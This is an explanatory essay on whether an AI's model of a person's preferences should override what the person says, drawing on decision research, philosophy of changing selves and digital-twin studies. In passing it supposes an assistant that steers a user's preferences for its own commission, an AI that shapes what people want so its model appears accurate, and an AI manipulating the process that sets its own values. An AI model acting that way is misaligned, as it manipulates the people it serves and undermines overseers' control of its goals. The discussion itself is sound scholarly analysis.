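Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets and choose between them in different ways. People set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually too little, so they price long shots too high. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds matter more. In a second experiment, people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. Their prices were lower and they reversed less often, but 46 of 66 still made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

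Students might be careless with imaginary money, so the researchers ran a third experiment in which they played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They coached 14 students individually and asked for each answer three times, reminding them of their earlier answers. Six of the students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

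The researchers then tried to correct the 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only after the experimenter showed them how he could keep taking their points indefinitely. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells the student the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. He has gained $2 and owns both bets again. The last two students refused to change their answers, insisting that they showed how they really felt.

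A machine that learned only from these students' choices would infer that they preferred the safe bets, while one that learned only from their prices would infer that they preferred the long shots. Either machine could predict new answers of the same kind well, yet a student could sincerely contradict it a few minutes later. The nine who gave way resolved their inconsistency, but nothing in the experiment shows that they did so by finding out which bet they had preferred all along. They may have formed that preference only then, under pressure from the experimenter.

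These results don't extend to everything people want. The researchers picked bets of nearly equal value, where a small shift of attention could change the choice, and nobody would expect a student to prefer losing $16 to winning it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note a similar limit in research on how choosing something makes people like it more, an effect that is most common when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. The case against hidden preferences is therefore strong for preferences about an evening at a restaurant, but weak for Ruth's wish to avoid nuts, which she is allergic to.

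### Constructed, but from what?

Armstrong tries to get around his own theorem with a plan that starts from the comparisons people make in their heads. The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence about what Ben imagines when he looks at the cake could rule out the possibility that he wants nothing.

Armstrong says that treating these mental comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption that the facts don't require. He speaks of synthesising a person's preferences rather than learning them. Because asking about a preference can create it, he would use short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible, and fix the preferences at one moment. The designers still have to choose how to group, weight and combine the answers, and he hopes that different reasonable choices will all avoid disaster.

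The machine in Armstrong's scene may be right that Ruth pictured an empty dance floor and disliked it. But its claim that "this is what you really prefer" also depends on the designers' rules for combining hundreds of such pictures, and she can reject those rules without being wrong about herself. His suggestion of involving her in the construction then looks more like a way to get a result that is hers than a way to soften her resistance.

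The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell start from things people say about themselves, such as that they thought they wanted a career in law until they tried it, or that they had only been following other people's expectations. Such remarks seem to describe mistaken beliefs about one's own values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats feelings of reward as evidence about what a person values, and updates its beliefs about values as it would any other beliefs.

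In their example, someone enjoys a plate of escamoles, learns that they are ant larvae, and feels disgusted. On reflection, the person blames the disgust on a built-in aversion to insects and decides that they may like escamoles after all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person really dislikes the dish and, independently, a 30% chance that they have the aversion, and that either would cause disgust. Feeling disgust raises the probability of real dislike to 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. If the person then learns that they have the aversion, that probability falls back to 30%.

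If this is how people come to know their values, a correction can make sense. Ruth could be wrong about what she values, and an assistant could point to evidence she had overlooked. But Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to learn about, which doesn't guarantee that those values exist. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. You can learn about the apple and predict how it will look next, though it exists only on the screen. Critics have replied that if half the apple turns blue, nobody can say whether the television has failed or the apple has changed. Likewise, two people with the same feelings of disgust could disagree forever about whether disgust is part of their values or interferes with them.

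Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct preferences, but think they construct them from reasons and values that are often quite stable. In their account, a person first evaluates each option by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, then weighs the standards against each other if they can, and then decides. The weighing may fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would decide the choice, but here it might change nothing.

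On this account, the assistant could be right that Ruth values conversation and likes atmosphere, but she would have no preference for it to report until she weighs the two on Friday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI, and that an assistant should instead meet standards for good assistants that the people affected should agree on. A good human assistant might tell Ruth, "You usually complain when you can't hear people," which reminds her of a reason and lets her weigh it herself.

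### Governing how preferences change

If people construct their preferences partly in conversation with an AI, the AI can satisfy someone by changing what they want. If an assistant recommends quiet restaurants to Ruth often enough, she may come to prefer them, and its model of her will then look accurate. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that designers should worry less about whether an AI matches people's preferences and more about how it influences those preferences over time.

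The model describes the person and the world together. Each step t includes a state of the world, a set of preferences θ, a set of beliefs, an action by the AI, and a way of presenting that action. All of these affect the next step. Preferences have layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints.

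| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, judging by the preferences they have at the end, isn't too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences don't move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline |
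| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences don't, on average, grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what they want, the more it keeps their options open |

Epistemic integrity is the most directly relevant to correction. Under it, the AI must not make factual errors worse and may reduce them where the evidence is reliable, but it doesn't cover moral disagreement. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about their education could be based on false beliefs about learning, and that correcting the beliefs changed the preferences. Telling Ruth about the peanut oil is a correction of this kind.

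Bounded influence limits how far any correction may push her. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences she would be expected to have at time t with this assistant and with the baseline. The constraint has two parts:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures her taste for quiet, and the assistant's remarks push it 0.02 further from the baseline each month. After a year the distance is 0.24, which is within a δ of 0.3. But the sum of the monthly distances exceeds a B of 1 in the tenth month, so the constraint detects a drift that no single month's distance would reveal. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance at any moment, so it would also allow a sudden jump of 0.24.

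Reflective endorsement judges a correction by what Ruth thinks of it at the end. It must be paired with bounded influence, because otherwise an assistant could pass the test by changing her until she approved. Inner coherence could give the assistant a reason to speak up when, for instance, Ruth takes on extra work to support her family and then never sees them. Empowerment is a reason for the assistant to keep the lively restaurants on her list when it is unsure, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment.

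Kanwal and Tran sketch the framework without testing it in an experiment, and they leave the measures and limits for others to choose. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, the constraint protects Ruth from manipulation but also stops the AI from helping an addict recover, as they acknowledge. They also keep a hidden target of their own, the person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody can observe directly, so someone still has to decide what counts as evidence of it.

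"You really prefer quiet places," from Armstrong's scene, is the hardest sentence to classify. It corrects a false belief Ruth has about herself if her taste for quiet is settled, and epistemic integrity allows that. If her taste is unsettled, the sentence helps create the preference it describes, and the assistant should count it as influence. The assistant can't determine which it is doing from her bookings alone.

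## When the person's later judgement contradicts the model

A model of someone's preferences is based on what they did and said up to a certain day, and people keep changing after that. Ruth's assistant may have been right about her in January but wrong by December. The right response when she disagrees with it depends on why she does.

The person may contradict the model because she has learned something new. Suppose she has eaten at the same quiet restaurant every month for years, but refuses to go this Friday because she has heard that the chef has left. Her tastes haven't changed, and the assistant is only missing the news about the chef.

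A person's tastes or values may also have changed. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) describes Anna, who becomes a vegetarian after changing her mind about the moral standing of animals. A model trained on what she used to eat would keep recommending meat.

Or the person may be having a lapse, in which drink, pain or strong temptation temporarily distorts their judgement. The man who is trying to stop drinking may order whisky tonight and regret it tomorrow.

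Finally, the AI may have changed the person's mind. Suppose Ruth's assistant earns a commission on home deliveries and has been telling her for six months how tiring restaurants are. She now says she would rather eat at home.

The table shows what each of the four positions would probably recommend.

| What happened | Act on the model | The person's word is final | Follow their reflective judgement | No hidden preference |
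|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth hears that the chef has left | Add the fact and book elsewhere | Book elsewhere | Book elsewhere | Book elsewhere |
| Anna becomes a vegetarian | Switch once the new evidence outweighs the old meals | Switch at once | Switch if she would stand by the change after careful thought | Switch, since no truer preference lies underneath |
| The drinker orders whisky | Refuse if the model predicts he is better off without it | Deliver it, unless he is too drunk to decide | Refuse if he would reject the order when sober and informed | Agree with him beforehand how to treat such orders |
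| Ruth turns against restaurants after the assistant's remarks | Serve the new preference, unless the model discounts its own influence | Do as she says, but tell her about the commission | Work out what she would want if she knew about the commission | Limit such influence before it happens |

The last column is the least certain, because denying that people have hidden preferences doesn't by itself determine what an assistant should do. The first column has a practical weakness in Anna's case, because a model that weights old and new choices equally, as Ruth's did, would be slow to switch.

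It can be hard to tell whether someone's values have really changed. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) describes someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. Perhaps they wanted physical pleasure at both ages and only their body changed. But he doubts that every change can be explained this way, since it isn't clear what single lasting preference would lead someone to avoid having children and then to put their child first once they had one.

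Ammann counts a change of values as genuine only if the person could have developed differently. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a powerful state can keep violence down. If both were possible, neither adult view was already in the child for a model to find.

### Preferences as of one moment

Armstrong's plan fixes a person's preferences at one moment, which avoids choosing between their earlier and later selves. Anything they say later counts only as evidence of what they preferred at that moment.

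He has several reasons for not simply trusting what people say later. Someone who reflects for a very long time may drift from view to view and settle on whichever one they happen to stop at. An AI may also interfere. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an AI with values of its own has a motive to manipulate the process that will give it new ones. The conclusion a person reaches can also depend on how they got there.

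Picking a moment is difficult because people have very few preferences in mind at any one time. Someone absorbed in writing an email isn't thinking about music, although they could say at once what music they like. Armstrong's plan therefore needs short hypothetical questions, which he calls one-step hypotheticals in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. Each leads the person to picture a situation and judge it. The question may come from a friend, an email or a television in the background, and the person doesn't have to answer aloud.

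Each question has to be the first Ruth hears within a short period, perhaps a week, so that no earlier question influences her answer. The AI therefore estimates how she would have reacted to each of a thousand questions if she had heard only that one. Nobody could run this test on a real person, so the AI has to predict nearly all the answers.

The questions can be about things she has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. Some questions lead to a long chain of reasoning instead of a single reaction. *Simple and composite partial preferences* uses an example from the Notre-Dame fire, in which ten firefighters could save a relic, but with a 10% chance that they would all die. Armstrong wants to treat answers reached through such reasoning separately, and to give less weight to preferences about extreme situations,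 where people's usual concepts may break down.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines many ways of asking someone what they would pay for a small violin, and he expects the answers to conflict. They average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. If nine morning answers average 5 and three evening answers average 7, the plain average is 5.5, but counting mornings and evenings equally gives 6. Armstrong would look to the person's meta-preferences to choose between such methods. He concedes that a real questioner could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted the later answers.

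A commenter replied that the first answers may be the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. This objection matters more for some preferences than for others. With the violin, a quick reaction may be all there is to learn. But Ruth's first reaction to a cottage in the country comes before she has considered the winters, and it would be odd to treat it as her settled preference just because nobody had influenced it.

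### What a rich man would want if he were poor

A preference about a distant situation is harder to determine. In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, Armstrong considers what a rich person would want if they were poor. If they actually became poor, they would put spending before saving, but they now expect that they would put saving first. They might also say they would ask their personal accountant to recommend the best plan for poor people.

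Armstrong discards the remark about the accountant because it rests on a false belief about what being poor is like. The expectation of saving is a real current preference, but the person will no longer hold it if they become poor. An AI that held them to it could leave them "railing against the preferences of their past self".

The person doesn't yet have the preference they would have when poor, and may never have it, so it is hard to treat that later judgement as the true one. The preference could also depend on how they became poor. Armstrong mentions medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a single dubious investment. Someone ruined by hospital bills might save all they can for the next illness, while someone who lost their savings in a bad investment might see little point in starting again. An AI that could influence how the person became poor could therefore also influence which preference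 it has to satisfy.

Armstrong doesn't choose between the present expectation and the future judgement, but hopes that a good method of combining preferences will give an acceptable result with either. He sees the poor person's anger as a partial version of the scene in which someone answers "no!" to the AI. He leaves this problem unsolved, though he suggests that people might agree to freeze their preferences with some guidance from the AI. He would rather avoid situations where it is unclear what someone's preferences would mean, such as a world of computer copies of people that are similar but not identical to the originals.

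An everyday assistant can often wait to hear what the person wants later. If Ruth becomes poor, she can say then whether she wants to save. The assistant has to rely on a prediction only when somebody must decide now for their later self, as with a pension.

### A husband who loses his ideals

Some people distrust their future judgement. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. In middle age he has lost those ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

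Parfit contrasts this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can refuse you later because addiction clouds your judgement. The Russian is of sound mind, and most people think that such a person can always release someone from a promise made to them. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound if she thinks the young man she promised no longer exists. On his view, a person's survival consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. It can therefore make sense to speak of earlier and later selves, much as historians divide a country's history into periods.

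In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that the argument undermines itself. Parfit holds that a promise can bind only the self who makes it, yet the young Russian is giving away land that a later self will inherit. The wife has also aged twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. If her husband's earlier self is gone, she may no longer be his wife, and the document requires a wife's consent. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories and character, so he should keep at least some of his right to release her from her promise.

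The wife still has a stronger reason to hold her husband to his earlier wishes than a model has to hold someone to their old preferences. The young Russian foresaw the conflict and asked her to side with him against his older self. Ruth never asked her assistant in January to side with her against her December self, so its record of her January tastes doesn't bind it as a promise would.

### A contented patient who once refused treatment

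As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and was, he wrote, one of the happiest people he had ever known. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, before her illness, Margo had signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. In his scenario, she now needs such treatment and is plainly enjoying her life.

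Dworkin thought doctors should follow the document. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argued that we respect competent people's decisions so that they can shape their lives by their own values. Like Feinberg, he didn't base this respect on people knowing best what is good for them, since competent people may do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. He thought someone with serious dementia had lost the ability to shape their life by their own values, so the last decision they made while they had it still stands.

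Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a statement refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. Dworkin accepts that this reasoning would deny treatment to a patient with dementia who pleads to live. He says we may be unable to refuse such a plea, or may have other good reasons to grant it, but granting it would still violate the patient's autonomy.

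The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard such documents when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she added that people tend to overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being, and that people with dementia often adapt to a life they once dreaded. They may also have forgotten the values behind their instructions, and their words and behaviour now express different preferences. Dresser thinks doctors and families should reject options that would be painful or distressing to the patient as they are now.

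Part of this dispute depends on why Margo signed. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was mistaken, much as the rich person was who expected to have an accountant. Her happiness is then a good reason to set the document aside. But she may have known that she could be happy and still not have wanted her life to end that way. In that case, her happiness doesn't show that her wish was a mistake, and Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree about whether that wish should decide what happens to her.

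Carter describes another reply to Dworkin, in which the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that even people with advanced dementia can hold things to be important, not merely want them. Carter goes further and argues that Margo's present settled dispositions are authentic preferences. In simple cases, where a painless treatment would save her life, Carter would overrule the document.

Dworkin's view gives little support to an assistant that has learned Margo's old values from her emails. He requires an actual past decision about the situation she is now in. Consistency with her former character isn't enough to justify refusing treatment, because autonomy is meant to let people make their own lives rather than have others choose the life they find most consistent. A model could be very accurate about the earlier Margo even if she never made such a decision.

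### Choosing for a self who doesn't exist yet

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices that will change the person who makes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like in a way that nothing else could, and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. Parents can't know beforehand what it will be like, and afterwards they may care about different things.

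This is a problem for one-step hypotheticals. If a question prompts Ruth to imagine having a child, she reacts without knowing what having one is like. Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates, since people can learn a good deal from raising a younger sibling or watching close friends become parents.

A model could also use other people's reports, but it would need to know which of those people Ruth resembles. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't yet know whether she will have an epidural can't assume that her own chance is 50%. Even a perfect prediction that Ruth would love being a parent wouldn't settle whether she should choose based on the preferences she has now or those she would have as a parent.

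Pettigrew began working on this question after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he proposes that people treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, but owes something to the future selves who will live with it, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices. The value of an option is a weighted average of how much each self values it:

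V(option) = w₁U(past) + w₂U(present) + w₃U(future)

The weights w add up to 1. The future self is the one who would exist if the person took that option. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to adopt. Her future self if she adopts is different from her future self if she doesn't, but all her selves rate the options on the same scale from 0 to 10.

| Self | Value of adopting | Value of not adopting | Weights that favour the present | Weights that favour the future |
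|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Present | 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Future | 10 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Adopting scores 5.4 and not adopting 6.5 if the weights favour the present, but adopting scores 6.8 and not adopting 6.4 if they favour the future. The method shows that it can be rational for Ruth to adopt although she doesn't currently want to, but it doesn't settle whether she should, because Pettigrew leaves the exact weights open. An assistant that used his method would have to get the weights from somewhere, and Ruth's preference about them might change once she was a parent.

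If future selves count, how they came to exist also matters. Pettigrew discusses a concern that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small changes to how someone presents a choice. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. If an assistant nudged Ruth towards adoption, it would have helped create the future self who scored adoption 10.

### Locking in mistakes

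Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a different objection in the discussion of Armstrong's theory. Armstrong would use each person's meta-preferences to decide what that person wants, and Dai thinks many people's meta-preferences are terrible. If some moral questions have right answers, a powerful AI that served everyone's present values could make people's moral mistakes permanent. If someone had done this in 1700, it would have preserved a great deal of support for slavery.

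Dai wants people to work out first how to settle philosophical questions at all (metaphilosophy). Failing that, he thinks the world would need to coordinate so that competition didn't push anyone into fixing values early. He also doubts that Armstrong can avoid metaphilosophy. If someone mainly wants to discover their values by doing philosophy, an AI that respects this wish has to learn to do philosophy well. Dai has since described the breakthrough he hopes for as a method of reflection so convincing that everyone eventually agrees with it.

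Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to someone's ordinary preferences if their meta-preferences were terrible. He thinks it very unlikely that there is a single true morality, but said he would defer to one if somebody gave compelling reasons for it. He aims for an adequate result rather than the best one. He also expects people's values to stabilize soon anyway, as people gain the power to modify themselves, and would rather start from a decent synthesis than let values drift until they happen to stop.

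This is a fair answer to the worry about a person with a few wild principles and otherwise decent wishes. It helps less with errors that also affect the person's ordinary preferences, as support for slavery often did. Armstrong admits that moral growth is hard to preserve. He considers a setting that would slowly make people less selfish, but thinks it would feel like a cheat because everyone would already know how they would end up.

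Ruth's assistant can rebuild its model of her every week, so that her January mistakes don't last. But each new model would include whatever the assistant had persuaded her of since the last one, and Armstrong wanted a fixed date to prevent that kind of influence.

### Telling a change of mind from a lapse

Pettigrew's example of a lapse is a man who plans at 1pm to spend five minutes on social media. At 1:05 he wants to stay for half an hour, and at 1:31 he wishes he had left after five minutes. His preference changed only while he was logged on, but when someone becomes a parent, the new preferences last. An assistant would therefore need to see whether the new judgement lasts after the person leaves the situation that produced it.

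Suppose the drinker says at midnight that he no longer wants to stop drinking, and the model assigns an 80% probability to this being a lapse. In the model, he has a 10% chance of repeating the statement on a sober morning if it was a lapse, and a 90% chance if he had really changed his mind. If he repeats it the next morning, the probability of a lapse falls to about 31%. If he repeats it on a second morning, and the two mornings count as independent evidence, it falls to about 5%. His purchases alone could not distinguish a lapse from a change of mind, because he might buy whisky every night in either case.

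According to Dworkin, a mildly demented person shows signs of still being in charge of their life when their choices are reasonably stable, fit their earlier character and contradict each other no more than most people's do. Stability and consistency are useful signs for an assistant too. Fit with earlier character is riskier, because a model that relied on it would treat every religious conversion as an error. It would be better to check whether the new judgement shows up in other parts of the person's life. Anna's change of mind is more credible if she also stops buying leather and can explain what persuaded her.

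The assistant would also need a record of what it had shown her. If it had sent her fifty articles about farm animals, her new diet might be stable and consistent but still largely the assistant's doing. To estimate its effect, it would have to compare her with similar people who hadn't received the articles.

Even a lasting judgement may not count as a change of mind. Margo may stay content for the rest of her life, but Dworkin would say that she can no longer revise her earlier decision. A model would have to observe what she can still understand and care about, as well as how long she has seemed happy. There also isn't always time to wait for more evidence. The decision about the whisky can wait until morning, but a Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding and begs for blood may have less than an hour. The only useful evidence may be whether he knows where he is, understands what the doctor is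 telling him and remembers what he signed.

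## Whether models or self-reports better predict what people choose and endorse

Ruth's assistant shouldn't overrule her unless its predictions are better than what she tells it. Researchers can test this, but they first have to decide whether a prediction should match what someone will choose next or what they will be glad of afterwards. A model may be good at predicting one and poor at predicting the other.

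### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an AI predicts people's choices better from their earlier choices or from their own description of how they choose. In the study, 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices in front of them, they wrote a prompt telling an AI how they liked to choose, then made 13 new choices of a similar kind. They had a reason to write a useful prompt, because the AI's choices could determine their bonus. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's earlier choices and another copy the prompt, and had each predict the new choices.

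| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The economic model estimates each person's attitude to risk and assumes people choose rationally but with some random error, as Ruth's assistant does. It did better than Claude, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude did three points better when it saw choices instead of prompts, a statistically significant gain.

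Two past choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt. Two choices from easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

People's prompts seem to have done worse because preferences about risk are hard to put into words. People's prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and included much more about expected value. An AI also needs some skill to write a good prompt. GPT-5.4 predicted no better from prompts it wrote itself than from people's own prompts.

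Choices had the largest advantage for people who broke a standard rule of rational choice. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under the standard theory, the person should still prefer the $30 option, but many people switch. For participants who never switched in this way or a closely related one, choices and prompts worked about equally well. For those who switched at all four opportunities, the advantage of choices was about six points larger.

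The averages also don't show that the better source differed between people. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked everyone whether the AI using their choices or the one using their prompts should decide for them. When one AI was better, people picked it only 56% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Most chose the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. So an assistant can't safely rely on people to tell it which source to use.

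The researchers also gave Claude and GPT-5.4 both sources. When the sources pointed to different choices, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think differences in training may explain the gap. If so, whether an assistant follows Ruth's description of her taste or her record could depend on which company's model she uses.

### What counts as a correct prediction

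A gap of three percentage points is less than half a choice in 13. It might be wider in ordinary use, since the researchers left out six people whose prompts contained nothing useful about their preferences. But the task favoured past choices, because Claude used choices between lotteries to predict more of the same kind. A model trained on the choices of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students would have predicted their prices for the same bets badly.

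The test also scores predictions against what people chose next, and they may have repeated their mistakes. If someone misreads one lottery in the first round and a similar one in the second, an AI that predicts the error is marked correct, while an AI using a prompt that correctly describes what the person was trying to achieve is marked wrong.

Ruth's order also differs from these prompts because she has said what she wants this Friday, whereas a prompt describes someone's taste in general and leaves the AI to apply it to new cases. The experiment counted the person's own choice in each new case as the correct answer, so by that standard Ruth's order can't be wrong. The results can help the assistant decide what to book when Ruth hasn't said anything about Friday, but they don't show that it should overrule her when she has.

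Some people in the experiment might have chosen differently if they had faced the same lotteries again. Nobody faced exactly the same lotteries twice, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 26% any model could have predicted.

### Language models that answer as a particular person

Researchers have measured that inconsistency in work on digital twins, which are language models that use information about a real person to answer as that person would. In the best-known early study, from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built a digital twin from each interview. The twins matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

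Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with public data in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and money. A few weeks later they repeated 88 of the questions, which they had kept out of the information given to the twins. For a yes-or-no question, a prediction scored 1 if it matched the person's answer and 0 if it didn't. For a question answered on a scale, the score fell in proportion to the prediction's distance from the real answer, so predicting 6 when someone had answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scored 0.83.

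The twins averaged 71.7%. On the same measure, people who answered the questions again matched their earlier answers 81.7% of the time, and random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins' average was therefore about 88% of people's own consistency.

That consistency is a fairer ceiling than 100% because people change their answers for passing reasons. If someone answers 5 in January and 6 in February, a twin shouldn't have to predict the January answer better than the February answer does. The comparison is also practical, since the alternative to using a twin is often to ask the person again.

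It isn't a strict limit, however. If Ruth books the kind of restaurant she likes 80% of the time, any two of her bookings will match only 68% of the time, because either one may be a lapse. A model that always predicts her favourite kind will be right 80% of the time. So a very good model could, in principle, predict Ruth's next booking better than her last booking does.

### How much is about the person?

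Predictions based only on how people usually answer can also score highly, so the twins' score of 88% of the ceiling doesn't by itself show that they model individuals well.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with returning participants from the same group, covering 164 outcomes. Twins with each person's full set of answers were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for twins that had only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, and 73.4% for the language model with no personal information. The full profiles improved the twins' ability to distinguish between people, but the correlation between twins' and people's answers to a given question averaged only about 0.20.

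Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used an even simpler comparison. For each question, they predicted that a person would give the average answer of everyone else. This method beat the language model in all four datasets they examined.

| Data | Language model's score | Score for other people's average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues' repeated questions | 72.7 | 75.6 |
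| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 |

In the first row, people's own consistency was 81.6, and other people's average answer came closer to that ceiling than the twins did. Park's 85% came from a similar comparison, and it doesn't show how much the agents knew about each person beyond what people usually say.

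Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate how individuals differed from it. Using the repeated questions, they estimated that 61% of the variation in these differences was stable and the rest was noise. No model can be expected to predict noise, so 61% is a stricter ceiling. The twins explained about 5% of the variation.

Most of the stable part varied from question to question. Ruth might care more than most people about noise and less about price, and knowing that she tends to give high ratings wouldn't reveal either preference. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

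A person's old answer is a self-report, so this result favours asking people what they want over inferring it from a general profile. It doesn't show that self-reports beat every model, because the twins had never seen the person's answer to the question. More relevant information seems to help. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins captured far more of what distinguished one person from another than on the other questions. Claude, in Ellis and Huang's study, was also given choices very similar to the ones it had to predict.

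The profiles also contained useful information that the twins didn't use. A simple statistical model explained about 15% of the individual variation, three times as much as the twins did, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question. Ruth's assistant might therefore do better with a statistical model fitted to many diners than with a language model that reads her history and answers as her.

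In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) similarly found that digital twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment but revealed little about which people differed from the average. Even on questions about political parties, where knowing someone's party should help, newer models and richer profiles didn't reliably let researchers collect less human data. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem when models predict personality from what people write, although a few combinations of model and trait showed clearer signs of individual prediction, most convincingly with GPT-4.

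Better models may change this. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than the older GPT-4.1 at predicting how people differed, but AI companies have released stronger models since. For now, a twin's prediction that Ruth would want a quiet dinner may mostly reflect that people in general like quiet dinners.

### Twins that are too sensible

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins built with six language models on Toubia and colleagues' tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations between people and their twins on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

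The twins also reasoned differently from the people they represented. One question describes a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins, depending on the model. In another task, an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Most of the models gave the right answer, 54, for nearly every twin.

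Someone might refuse the vaccine on reflection because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The twins accept the vaccine on behalf of almost everyone, so they don't identify the people who hold this view, and the vaccine result doesn't show that they give people's idealised preferences with the mistakes removed. If a twin's answer were used to correct one of these people, the correction would come from the language model's usual answer and not from anything it had learned about that person.

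Zhang and Ma conclude that twins are most defensible for broad patterns, such as which of a person's traits are relatively strong, and least defensible where individual differences or ordinary human errors matter. They also found that the relevance of the information mattered more than the amount. For predicting personality, using only closely related answers worked nearly as well as using everything known about the person.

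### When a longer visit is a worse one

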